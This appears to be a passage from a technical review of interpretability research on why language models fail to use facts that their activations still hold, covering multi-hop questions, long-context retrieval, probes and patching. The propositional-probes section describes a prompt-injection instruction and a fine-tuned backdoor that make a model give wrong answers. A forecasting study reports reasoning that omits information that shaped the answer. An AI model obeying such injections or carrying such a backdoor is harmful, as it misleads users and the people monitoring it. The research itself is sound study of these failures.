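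In practice, the gains depend on what else makes a question hard, since more depth doesn't help much if a model can't find the right documents. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, tested eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on questions that combine facts from two to four documents, mixed with irrelevant ones. Asking for reasoning first raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 36.4% to 44.6%, the largest gain among the eight. The smallest gain was under one point, and some of the small models mostly ignored the request.

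The order of the documents can also make information arrive too late. If the document for the second step comes first, the causal mask prevents its tokens from using information in the first-step document. In models that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned on this task, reversing the document order lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.3 points. Letting the context tokens attend in both directions during fine-tuning raised accuracy in all eight models, by 0.5 to 7.8 points.

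### Two steps without written reasoning

Two-step questions remain hard for some recent models even when the prompt states all the facts. One test in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asks for a birth year that takes two steps to find. Guessing scores 33.3%. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, the best transformers scored only about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

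Larger commercial models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year (1900 + the atomic number of technetium). GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34% on three-step questions, but every model was at or near chance on four-step ones. Greenblatt designed the questions so that guessing common answers would score below 5%. However, Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so it may occasionally have used hidden reasoning.

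Shortcuts can inflate such results. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may say "United States" because texts often mention the country with Johansson. Greenblatt's chains through atomic numbers and ages at death make this kind of association unlikely.

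Gemini and Opus got their higher scores with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-step questions. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, but doesn't increase the number of layers it can apply in sequence. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that rows of dots raised DeepSeek V3's score from 61% to 70% on questions such as the last letter of an Indian state's capital. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, because the causal mask prevents those positions from using the question.

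Brauer and colleagues also asked the model for sums of two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When the model failed, the logit lens still detected both numbers at the filler tokens, but not their sum. The model had looked up both numbers but failed to add them, so a monitor could detect both even though the model had never computed the right answer.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can take more steps without writing them out. Subramani tested it in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...* (2026) with 24 handwritten questions. One requires a model to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra always answered this question correctly, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream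 capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol scored zero. When it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score fell to 20%.

Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing each token. According to OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), its computation is no more than about twice as deep as GPT-4's. Subramani suggests that looping helps by giving the model repeated access to facts stored in its early layers, which is also how Zhang and colleagues repaired their small transformer. But Astra and Sol may differ in many other ways, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general ability, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of looping.

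## Long contexts: finding the right item and still answering wrongly

In a long context, a model can fail even on a single-step question. *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023), made this widely known. They gave models a list of documents or random key-value pairs, asked about one item and varied its position. The models retrieved items from the middle less reliably than items near either end. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) warns that this does not make the middle of a prompt safe to delete, since text that a model uses poorly may still contain the answer.

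### How newer models do

Some newer models don't show the effect on simple questions. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash found single facts accurately at any position, even near its context limit. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth. Two other models still had trouble in the middle, where GPT-5 mini dropped to about 80%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to nearly 50% on questions that required an inference.

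Finding one item among several similar ones is harder, but models improved quickly during 2026. In a test called MRCR v2, the user makes the same request several times in a long conversation, and the model must reproduce one particular reply. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, with eight identical requests and contexts of up to about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

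Position can still matter a great deal when the task involves more than retrieval. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of reasoning tasks placed at the end of a 64,000-token context and 8% of those placed in the middle. On the word-level and paragraph-level tasks in *MGAL* (2026), accuracy was also lowest in the middle. When filling in a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle, but *MGAL* attributes this to superficial cues such as repeated words.

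Researchers need a model's activations to find out why it misses an item, so they have mostly studied small open models, which also make far more of these mistakes.

### "Know but don't tell"

Lu and colleagues took both of their tasks from *Lost in the Middle*. One was the search through 100 pairs of random identifiers, and the other was a question answered by one of 30 documents in the prompt. They ran these prompts through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a Gemma model, saved the vector at the last token after every layer, and trained a linear probe for each layer to predict which pair or document was relevant. The training and test prompts shared no pairs or documents.

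For the identifiers, probe accuracy rose with each layer and was perfect by layer 13, even though the models often gave a wrong identifier or replied that the item wasn't there. For the documents, the best probe was also more accurate than the model's answers wherever the relevant document appeared. When that document was in the middle, probe accuracy peaked at a later layer and then declined.

Lu and colleagues compared overall accuracies, which still give a minimum for how often the probe is right and the model wrong. If the probe is right on a share $p$ of all questions and the model on a share $m$, this happens on at least a share $p - m$ of them. When the probe is nearly perfect, that minimum covers almost all of the model's errors.

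However, the probe identifies only a position in the list, which takes about 6.6 bits for 100 pairs, compared with 128 bits for an identifier. The model also writes the identifier over many tokens and can retrieve each piece from the context as it goes. At the end of the prompt, it may therefore need to represent only where to start copying, much as CodeLlama carried the location of "peach" rather than the word. The error could then occur during copying. A model that copies each of 20 tokens correctly 97% of the time gets the whole string right only 54% of the time.

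Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model might know where a document is and still fail to use what it contains, so their phrase "know but don't tell" overstates what the identifiers show.

The result also can't show that information stayed at its content token, since the probe reads the answer position. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters in a word, probed both kinds of position. Its probes recovered the count at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers, but the signal was weaker at the position where the model predicts the answer, either because information was lost on the way or because its format changed.

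Lu and colleagues also ran the document task with 35 to 50 documents. For each position in the list, they compared the layer where the probe peaked with how often the model answered correctly. Accuracy was lower at positions where the probe peaked later, and the trend was statistically significant ($p < 5 \times 10^{-5}$). This fits the idea that information can arrive too late for the remaining layers to use. But because each data point is a position rather than a question, the trend could have another explanation. Documents in the middle might get weak attention, which could both delay the signal and cause wrong answers, even if the delay itself did no harm. Comparing right and wrong answers for documents in the same position would be a better test, and back-patching would be a stronger one.

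### Two tasks with planted rivals

Karim and colleagues avoided the problem of long identifiers by using one-token answers, so their probe could test for the answer itself. Their easier task is the KEY1 prompt, in which "apple" is the right answer and "banana", the value of KEY2, is the competing one. In the harder task, a single key is set to "alpha", then "beta", then "gamma", and the model has to give the first value, so a model that favours recent text will get it wrong. In both tasks the model chooses among about 50 candidate words, so a random guess is right 2% of the time.

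The filler between the facts and the question adds to the difficulty. In the main experiments, it repeats a rival word such as "banana" twelve times at regular intervals.

Karim and colleagues divide errors into two kinds, using the logits $z$ at the answer position. With $C$ for the set of candidates and $V$ for the correct one, they define

$$\text{gate margin} = \max_{v \in C} z(v) - \max_{x \notin C} z(x)$$

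$$\text{value margin} = z(V) - \max_{v \in C,\, v \neq V} z(v)$$

If the gate margin is negative, the model writes something that isn't a candidate, such as a punctuation mark. This is an answer-mode error. If the gate margin is positive but the value margin is negative, the model writes a wrong candidate.

| Model | Task | Filler tokens | Accuracy | Wrong-candidate share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
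| Qwen2.5-3B | Two keys | 256 | 10.7% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | First value | 256 | 4.3% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Two keys | 2,048 | 38.5% | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | First value | 2,048 | 0.1% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Two keys | 256 | 99.5% | 100% (about 4 errors) |
| Gemma-2-2B | First value | 256 | 80.1% | 99% |

In most of the errors in these runs, the model answered with a wrong candidate, but that depends on the filler. When Karim and colleagues filled the gap with a single repeated token, Qwen2.5-3B scored 3% on the two-key task after 128 tokens. At 1,024 tokens it scored zero, and all its errors were answer-mode errors. The planted rival candidates therefore largely determine which kind of error the model makes.

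These results also qualify Yinuo Liu's finding that neutral text is nearly harmless, since a single repeated token is much stranger than the neutral filler in the prompts about the river's secret code. Liu found a similar effect with blank space, which lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 59.1% to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens.

The two studies also used different kinds of rivals. Most of the loss in accuracy in Liu's experiments came from statements that gave the river a second code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models answered 97% to 100% of questions correctly without such a statement, but only 25% to 52% with at least one. Nothing in the prompt indicates which code is right, so many of these errors come from ambiguity in the question. The questions in Karim and colleagues' tasks have only one right answer, so choosing a wrong candidate is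 a clearer failure.

### What the probe recovers

For the probes, Karim and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on 800 prompts per condition. They trained a linear probe on the answer position in half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, reporting its accuracy on wrong-candidate errors. Multiplying the rates gives the approximate share of all trials in which the model chose a wrong candidate and the probe found the right one:

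| Task and filler | Model accuracy | Probe on errors: embedding / layer 18 / last layer | Probe right, model wrong (share of all trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys, 256 tokens | 20.0% | 2% / 8% / 74% | 38% |
| Two keys, 512 tokens | 0.0% | 1% / 3% / 39% | 38% |
| First value, 256 tokens | 6.9% | 2% / 4% / 35% | 25% |
| First value, 512 tokens | 0.0% | 2% / 2% / 12% | 12% |

On the two-key task, the probe's accuracy on errors fell by almost half between 256 and 512 tokens. The model chose wrong candidates more often, however, so the share of all trials in which it did so while the probe was right stayed the same. The model's accuracy in the first row is almost twice the 10.7% in the earlier table, though the setting is nominally the same. Karim and colleagues note that the candidate words could differ slightly between experiments, so the model may be quite sensitive to the choice of words.

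The 2% chance level is too low a baseline for these probes. It assumes a guess among 50 words, but the two-key template contains only two of them. A probe that detected only which candidates were in the prompt, and not which one belonged to KEY1, could be right about half the time, or a third of the time on the first-value task. Only the 74% result is well above these levels. Even there, the rival word appears many more times than the correct one, so a probe could succeed by picking the rarer word.

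A simple control, like the one in *Legible Failures*, would keep the text the same but ask for KEY2 instead. A probe that had only learned to prefer the rarer word would still pick "apple", which would now be wrong. Karim and colleagues don't report such a test, though the probe's near-total failure at layer 18 suggests that word frequency isn't easy to read everywhere in the network.

If the 74% remains after that control, attention carried the correct value to the answer position, but the value may have arrived too late for the model to use.

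### Which late layers matter

Patching gives some evidence about timing. Karim and colleagues built about 160 pairs of prompts per model with the same keys and values at the same positions. One prompt had random filler and the other had planted rivals. They then copied the output of one attention block or one MLP from the successful run into the failing one. With $m$ for the correct word's lead over its rival, they measured

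$$\text{restoration} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{failing}}}{m_{\text{successful}} - m_{\text{failing}}}$$

In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, patching the attention output restored 18% of the lead at layer 33 and 11% at layer 32. The largest effects from attention were 23% in the Llama model and 36% in the Gemma model. These patches act near the end of the network, where few layers are left to process what attention brings in. But Karim and colleagues patched only the last eight layers, so they could have missed larger effects earlier on.

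They also found two heads in Gemma-2-2b-it with opposite effects on the first-value task. Deleting a head in layer 25 from the failing run raised the correct word's lead by 0.51 logits, so that head had been pushing the output toward the wrong value. Deleting one in layer 22 lowered the lead by 0.32 logits, so it had been pushing the output away from the wrong value.

Patching the last MLP in Qwen gave a restoration of −20%, meaning that the answer got worse when the successful run's MLP output replaced the failing run's. Karim and colleagues conclude that late MLPs corrupt the correct answer. I find this unconvincing, because the result suggests that the MLP had been giving the correct word more support in the failing run than in the successful one. Late MLPs may suppress whichever candidate is ahead. In Llama, the MLPs' effects were small and went in both directions.

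### Restating the fact near the question

If the trouble is that the fact is too far away, repeating it closer to the question should help. Karim and colleagues inserted a short statement of the correct value every 128 tokens in the last stretch of filler. On the two-key task with 1,024 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. Most of the other long-distance results also improved greatly:

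| Model | Task | Filler tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | First value | 1,024 | 0.0% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Two keys | 2,048 | 0.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | First value | 1,024 | 0.3% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | First value | 2,048 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | First value | 1,024 | 44.0% | 96.8% |

Karim and colleagues explain the gains with a theorem about chains. If information passes through $k$ noisy steps and each keeps at most a fraction $\alpha$ of it, at most $\alpha^k$ remains. With $\alpha = 0.99$, less than 0.004% would remain after 1,024 steps. The mathematics is correct, but the information need not pass through every step, because attention at the answer position can take the value directly from the original token, however far back that is.

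Restating a fact reduces the distance, but it also adds several correct copies to offset the planted rivals and makes the most recent statement a correct one. In a more natural test with notes, Gemma-2-9b-it scored 33% with no filler, and restating the fact raised this to 100%. Without restatement, its accuracy rose to 82% as the filler grew to 2,048 tokens, so distance can't have been the main problem there. Karim and colleagues designed controls that insert an irrelevant statement or the wrong value but report no results for them.

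They attribute the failure of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at 2,048 tokens to answer-mode errors, which restating the value doesn't fix. That can't be the whole explanation, because even after the restatements, the correct word trailed the best wrong candidate by 1.35 logits on average. The model would probably have made many mistakes even if it could only choose among the candidates.

This kind of restatement requires already knowing which fact the question needs. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* tested a version without this requirement by adding a second copy of the task at the end of the context. At 8,000 tokens, accuracy matched that of tasks originally placed at the end, but at 64,000 tokens the copy helped less reliably.

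Karim and colleagues present their results as evidence about synthetic tasks and leave open whether the same mechanisms explain failures on ordinary documents. Their probes cover only one 3-billion-parameter model, and the filler is designed to mislead it. The 74% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often larger models fail to use a fact available to them.

### Failing to find evidence and failing to combine it

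Questions that draw on two documents are a more natural test. One such question asks which county the racing driver Lloyd Dane was born in. One document says he came from Eldon, Missouri, and another says Eldon is in Miller County. A model can fail because it overlooks one of these documents, or because it finds both but doesn't combine them.

To separate the two, *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) added an instruction that names the two relevant documents by number. Each context had 18 documents, divided into beginning, middle and final groups of six. The paper tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of questions. MuSiQue, which includes the question about Dane, uses Wikipedia text, while NeoQA uses invented news stories so models can't answer from memory.

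On MuSiQue, accuracy depended much more on which group the documents were in than on the distance between them. Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of questions correctly with both documents in the first group and 18.7% with both in the middle group. With one document in each, it answered 21.5% correctly, which is below the average of those two scores. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect because the document that is harder to find limits accuracy.

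An instruction naming the right documents raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 5 to 12 points when they were in the middle or final group, and by 2 to 7 points when they were in the first. On NeoQA, both the gains and the original effect of position were smaller. This is good evidence that models overlook usable documents. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the instruction also reduces the search from 18 documents to two, which may make the facts easier to combine. They therefore treat the gain as an upper limit on the accuracy models lose by overlooking evidence.

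They also gave the models only the two relevant documents. For Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue, the results can be put together like this:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 18 documents, no instruction | about 23% |
| All 18 documents, relevant ones named | about 33% |
| Only the two relevant documents | 40% |

Naming the documents recovers a little over half of the accuracy the model loses to the other 16. But the model still gets about 60% of the questions wrong when there is nothing left to search. Some of those answers are right but marked wrong because the scoring requires an exact match, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a more lenient rule would add 8 to 15 points. Even so, overlooked evidence explains most of the effect of position but not most of the errors.

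The instruction seems to change where the model attends. In Qwen2.5-7B, attention shifted towards the named documents, mainly in the deeper layers. Zhang and colleagues measured this on 100 examples that the model answered correctly with the instruction, prioritising those it had answered wrongly without the instruction, so the shift may be less pronounced in general. They did not probe the activations, so it is unclear whether the overlooked facts were missing from the answer position or present there but outranked.

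When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning, it was much less sensitive to instructions that named the wrong documents, but it used about six times as many output tokens on NeoQA. Instructions that named the right documents still raised its score on MuSiQue by 3 to 5 points, so even when it reasoned, it had sometimes missed evidence in its context without them.

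## Correct internal record, wrong answer

Probes can be more accurate than the model's own answers, even on short, simple prompts. Researchers have found this gap in reading comprehension, arithmetic, causal reasoning, factual recall and vision, in models that show no sign of deliberately giving false answers.

A gap like this has two possible explanations. The model may have worked out the answer and failed to express it. Or it may hold only the ingredients of the answer, which the trained probe then combines. Even a linear probe can do some of this work. Suppose an activation represents two numbers, $a$ and $b$, along perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length one. A probe trained on sums will learn the direction $w = u + v$, and

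$$w^{\top}(a\,u + b\,v) = a + b$$

A probe can produce a correct sum that the model never computed. DeepSeek V3, for instance, sometimes looked up two numbers without adding them. A probe trained on sums might still have produced the total, which would have wrongly suggested that the model knew the answer.

### Propositional probes

The clearest evidence that a model holds the right facts comes from probes at content tokens. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng and colleagues gave short texts about two people to Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 with 40 layers. Each text states both people's country, occupation and favourite food, six facts in all, taken from fixed lists. Their algorithm turns the activations into statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru):

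1. At every token, four probes test for a name, a country, an occupation and a food. Each probe has one direction per value on its list and picks the value whose direction has the highest dot product with the layer-20 activation. If every product is below a threshold, it outputs nothing.
2. For each country, occupation or food it detects, the algorithm measures how strongly that token is bound to each name.
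3. It assigns the attribute to the name with the strongest binding.

The binding measure relies on the matching tags that models add to a name and its attribute. To find the directions that hold these tags, Feng and colleagues moved the tags of both pairs to their midpoint, which left the model guessing who lived where. They then calculated which small changes $x$ to a name's activation and $y$ to a country's would together raise the probability $F(x,y)$ of a correct answer. The matrix of second derivatives, $H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F$, summarises these effects. Its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, were enough to swap two people's countries in the model's answers. With those directions as the columns of $U$ and their strengths in $S$, the binding between tokens $s$ and $t$ is

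$$d(s,t) = Z_s^{\top}\, U S^2 U^{\top} Z_t$$

where $Z$ is the layer-15 activation. The measure therefore reflects something the model itself uses to answer questions.

Feng and colleagues built the probes from simple template sentences, then tested them on new template sentences, on stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly. "Exact" in the table is the share of texts for which the output has all six facts right. "Overlap" is the number of facts in both the output and the true list, divided by the number in either, so one wrong country gives 5/7, or 0.71.

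| Text | Probes: exact / overlap | Answers: exact / overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.97 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 / 0.78 | 0.40 / 0.78 |
| Template sentences, injected instruction | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.07 / 0.49 |
| Stories, injected instruction | 0.55 / 0.90 | 0.04 / 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, injected instruction | 0.24 / 0.76 | 0.06 / 0.51 |
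| Spanish stories, backdoor | 0.09 / 0.68 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The injected instruction "Always answer the opposite" sharply reduced the accuracy of the model's answers but barely affected the probes. If the instruction had come after the text, the causal mask would have kept it from changing what the probes detected in the text's tokens. But it came first, so attention could have carried it to those tokens. The result shows that the internal record remained largely intact despite the injection. Because the instruction called for wrong answers, the result doesn't show a failed attempt to answer correctly.

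To create the backdoor, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. Afterwards, none of its answers were right, but the probes still recovered most of the facts. The probes got all six facts right in 9% of texts, down from 26%, so the fine-tuning changed the record or its format to some extent.

The gender bias test is the only one of the three in which the model was neither asked nor trained to give wrong answers. Each text states the genders of two people whose occupations have strong gender stereotypes. One text might describe a female CEO, for example. The model had to complete "The gender of the CEO is", while the probe compared the binding of "CEO" to "male" and to "female". Both were less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, but the probe's accuracy fell much less. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects both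 how the model builds its internal record and how it uses that record to answer. A monitor based on the record would therefore have some of the same bias.

The probes' own errors come mostly from unrecognised words. On the stories, the four probes found all the right values in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of texts. If their errors were independent, all four would succeed in 68% of texts. The actual exact score was 55%, so wrong pairings would explain the smaller part of the loss. But when a text included three people, the binding measure barely distinguished the second from the third.

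The evidence here favours the view that the model has the answer. Without the injected instruction, it answers perfectly from the same template sentences, so it can evidently use what it stores about them. The names and attributes are written in the text, so finding them in the internal record proves little, but finding how they are paired is stronger evidence because no single word contains the pairing. When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 binding directions with random ones, the overlap fell to 0.33, the score for assigning every attribute to the same person.

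### Planted errors in arithmetic

Detecting a problem in the context is different from predicting a wrong answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and 1,400 partly worked solutions to them. In 900 of the solutions, one step attributed to the model contains a mistake, and later steps carry the wrong number forward. The number might be off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit, or it might come from adding instead of multiplying or using 80% where the problem needs 20%.

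The probes took the activation at the last token of the prompt, or the average over the whole prompt, and not the activation at the mistake itself. They were almost perfect at distinguishing corrupted solutions from clean ones. Goel and colleagues then tested whether the same scores, among corrupted solutions only, were higher when the mistake led to a wrong final answer on a problem the model otherwise solved:

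| Model | Detecting the mistake (AUROC, last token) | Predicting the failure (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 |

The failure scores are no better than chance. This is unsurprising because every corrupted solution had the same label in training, so the probes weren't trained to score harmful mistakes higher than harmless ones. A probe trained directly on failures might do better, but Goel and colleagues don't report one.

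The models also solved so few of these problems that the planted mistakes made little difference. Qwen3-4B solved 29.1% of clean problems and 27.9% of corrupted ones, so even a perfect detector would raise the estimated chance of a wrong answer only from 70.9% to 72.1%. Under the paper's formula, the comparison group also includes problems that the model fails without any planted mistake, and these must make up most of the group.

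It is also unclear how much the detection depends on understanding the arithmetic. A corrupted solution contains different numbers from a clean one and sometimes different units. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the average of the token embeddings reached an AUROC of about 0.91. No layer has run at that point, so the probe can depend only on which tokens the prompt contains, although Goel and colleagues attribute the result to later tokens that have absorbed the corruption. At the last token, the AUROC rose from 0.50 at the embedding to around 0.9 after one layer. A single attention layer could produce that jump by passing on a rough average of the same embeddings.

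Two further tests weaken the surface explanation but don't rule it out. Holding out whole problems changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, but the 500 problems come from only 12 templates, so the training data still included similar problems. The stronger test used a type of mistake that was absent from the probes' training data. The probes still scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on answers that were off by one, the hardest case. A probe that detected only unusually large numbers or odd units would not do that well.

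The four models without written reasoning each gave 258 answers and never expressed doubt. When asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave extreme values, and high-confidence answers were wrong about as often as low-confidence ones.

Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger repairs. On 65 corrupted solutions in Qwen2.5-3B, they compared three:

| Repair | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken |
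|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to check again | 0 | 0 |
| Generate the suspicious step again | 21 | 16 |
| Sample several next steps and keep the one with the lowest error score | 4 | 1 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, sampling several steps corrected four answers and made no correct answers wrong, but it takes roughly ten times as much compute at inference. Regenerating the step reduced the share of solutions the probe flagged from nearly all to about a third, but overall accuracy improved little. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that what the probe detects isn't the immediate cause of the wrong answers. A simpler explanation for the small gain is that removing a planted mistake can only restore the model's normal performance, which was poor.

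### The direction of cause and effect

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report an even larger gap. They used 80 questions from CLadder, a causal-reasoning benchmark. The premises of these questions contradict common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. In nine instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a linear probe at the last token of the prompt recovered the direction of cause with at least 96.9% accuracy, but the models' Yes/No answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

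Ding and Zhang trained the probe only on questions that agree with common sense, and checked several possible problems:

- "Yes" is the right answer to 47.5% of the questions, so a lopsided answer key doesn't explain the low accuracy.
- At two layers fixed in advance, the probe still scored at least 91.9%.
- The logit lens scored between 50% and 58%, so the earlier layers didn't already favour the right word.
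- A probe trained on random labels averaged 64% to 69%, about 30 to 36 points below the real one.

However, the probe and the model may have been scored on different tasks. The data contain two versions of each question, one asking whether $c$ causes $e$ and the other whether $e$ causes $c$. The probe appears to have been trained to identify which version the prompt contains. Its accuracies are multiples of 1/160, which fits 80 questions and their reversals, whereas the model's Yes/No scores cover only 80 questions. Since the right answer is "Yes" about half the time, a probe could identify the version perfectly without detecting the right answer. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the format of the question. Probes trained on one wording also averaged only 67% accuracy on other wordings.

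They therefore rely more on a controlled set of prompts that separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's Yes/No answers were both right on all of these prompts. This makes the probe more credible but provides no cases where the internal record was correct and the answer was wrong. In a harder version that withheld two kinds of prompt from training, the probe scored 8% on one of them, while the model still answered every question correctly.

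The answers also don't support the claim that models revert to common sense. A model that did so would get nearly all the unusual questions wrong and nearly all the ordinary ones right, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 50% on the unusual questions and 54% on the ordinary ones. Two of the other models answered "Yes" every time.

In Qwen2.5-7B, erasing the direction associated with a question and its reversal removed 96% of the difference between the model's outputs for the two, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. But pushing activations along the same direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Ding and Zhang then took 42 questions the model had got wrong and replaced the last-layer vector with one from a question it had got right. This gave the correct answer in 24 cases, compared with 13 for vectors from random questions. However, as in the counting study, replacing this vector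 transfers the other question's answer. The 24 successes are the cases where that answer was also correct for the original question, so they don't show what the original activations contained.

The format of the question made a much bigger difference. In this test, Qwen2.5-7B was right 26.3% of the time when asked a Yes/No question about whether $c$ causes $e$, and 98.8% of the time when asked to choose between "$c \to e$" and "$e \to c$". So the model can state the direction of causation, which is probably also what the probe detects. The study doesn't establish that the model had an internal record of the right answer to the Yes/No question.

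### Facts the model recognises but doesn't produce

A model can also fail to state a fact it learned in training, which involves no transfer from a content token in the prompt. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of such a fact by how well a score $S$ ranks possible answers to a question $q$. If $A$ is the set of correct answers and $B$ the set of plausible wrong ones, then

$$K_q(S) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a,b) \in A \times B \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,b)}{|A|\,|B|}$$

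A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its activations gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every score based on its output probabilities.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Two of the candidate answers are correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four are wrong, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B is more likely to generate the correct answer than the wrong one in three of these pairs, so $K$ is 0.375. When the model is shown each candidate and asked whether it is correct, it gives "correct" a higher probability for the correct answer in five pairs. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight.

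Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Among the scoring methods based on output probabilities, asking the model to judge a candidate answer always worked best. The probe's advantage over that method averaged 40% across the models, but it was 57% in Gemma-2-9B and only 14% in Llama-3-8B.

The probe takes its input after the model has processed both the question and a proposed answer, so it only has to recognise whether that answer is correct, which is easier than producing the name. The comparison with the model's own judgement is fair in this respect because both evaluate the same proposed answer.

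The probe's training data shared no facts with the test questions, so it can't have learned the answers from its labels, and the facts must come from the model. But the probe was trained on 2,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and could have learned from them how to recognise a correct answer in the activations. The model had no such training for its own judgements, which may explain part of the gap. A fairer test would also fine-tune the model to judge answers on the same examples.

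In the most surprising cases, the probe ranked the correct answer first, but the model never generated it. Gekhman and colleagues still found this in 7.2% of questions when they also required the listed answer to have a probability below 1%. A probe that only tracked how likely the model was to write each answer would have ranked these answers near the bottom, so it is more plausible that the model had stored the fact.

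Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. The probe can't select a correct answer that was never sampled. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts of world events would be right. The probes pooled activations over the model's written reasoning, and their estimates matched actual success rates much better than the model's stated confidence did. But training on outcomes gives a probe an advantage, because it learns how often forecasts succeed. Better calibration therefore doesn't by itself show that the model had an internal estimate of its chances of being right.

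Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles from the prompts. In 23% of the cases where this substantially changed the forecast, the written reasoning did not reflect the change. The information had affected the answer in those cases and was missing only from the explanation.

### A map learned from context

Lepori and colleagues placed words on a hidden grid and found that a model's activations can mirror the grid's layout even when the model can't reliably use it. In a harder task, the prompt contained a long random walk through the grid, followed by up to ten examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the one two squares below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. The best open models reached about 40% accuracy on a four-by-four grid. Some of them exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty.

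When the words from the walk appeared again in the examples, their activations matched the grid less well. The layout had apparently not carried over to where the model needed it. Reasoning models that write out their steps did better but were still unreliable.

Lepori and colleagues averaged each word's activations over stretches of 50 tokens and measured, without a trained probe, whether words that were neighbours on the grid had more similar activations. But this similarity could arise without anything like a map. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid. If attention mixes some of the previous word into each word's vector, neighbours will become more similar on average, even if the model has no way to find the word two squares below. In that case, the activations would contain only the information needed to build a map, and the researchers would be building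 it by averaging.

### Vision-language models

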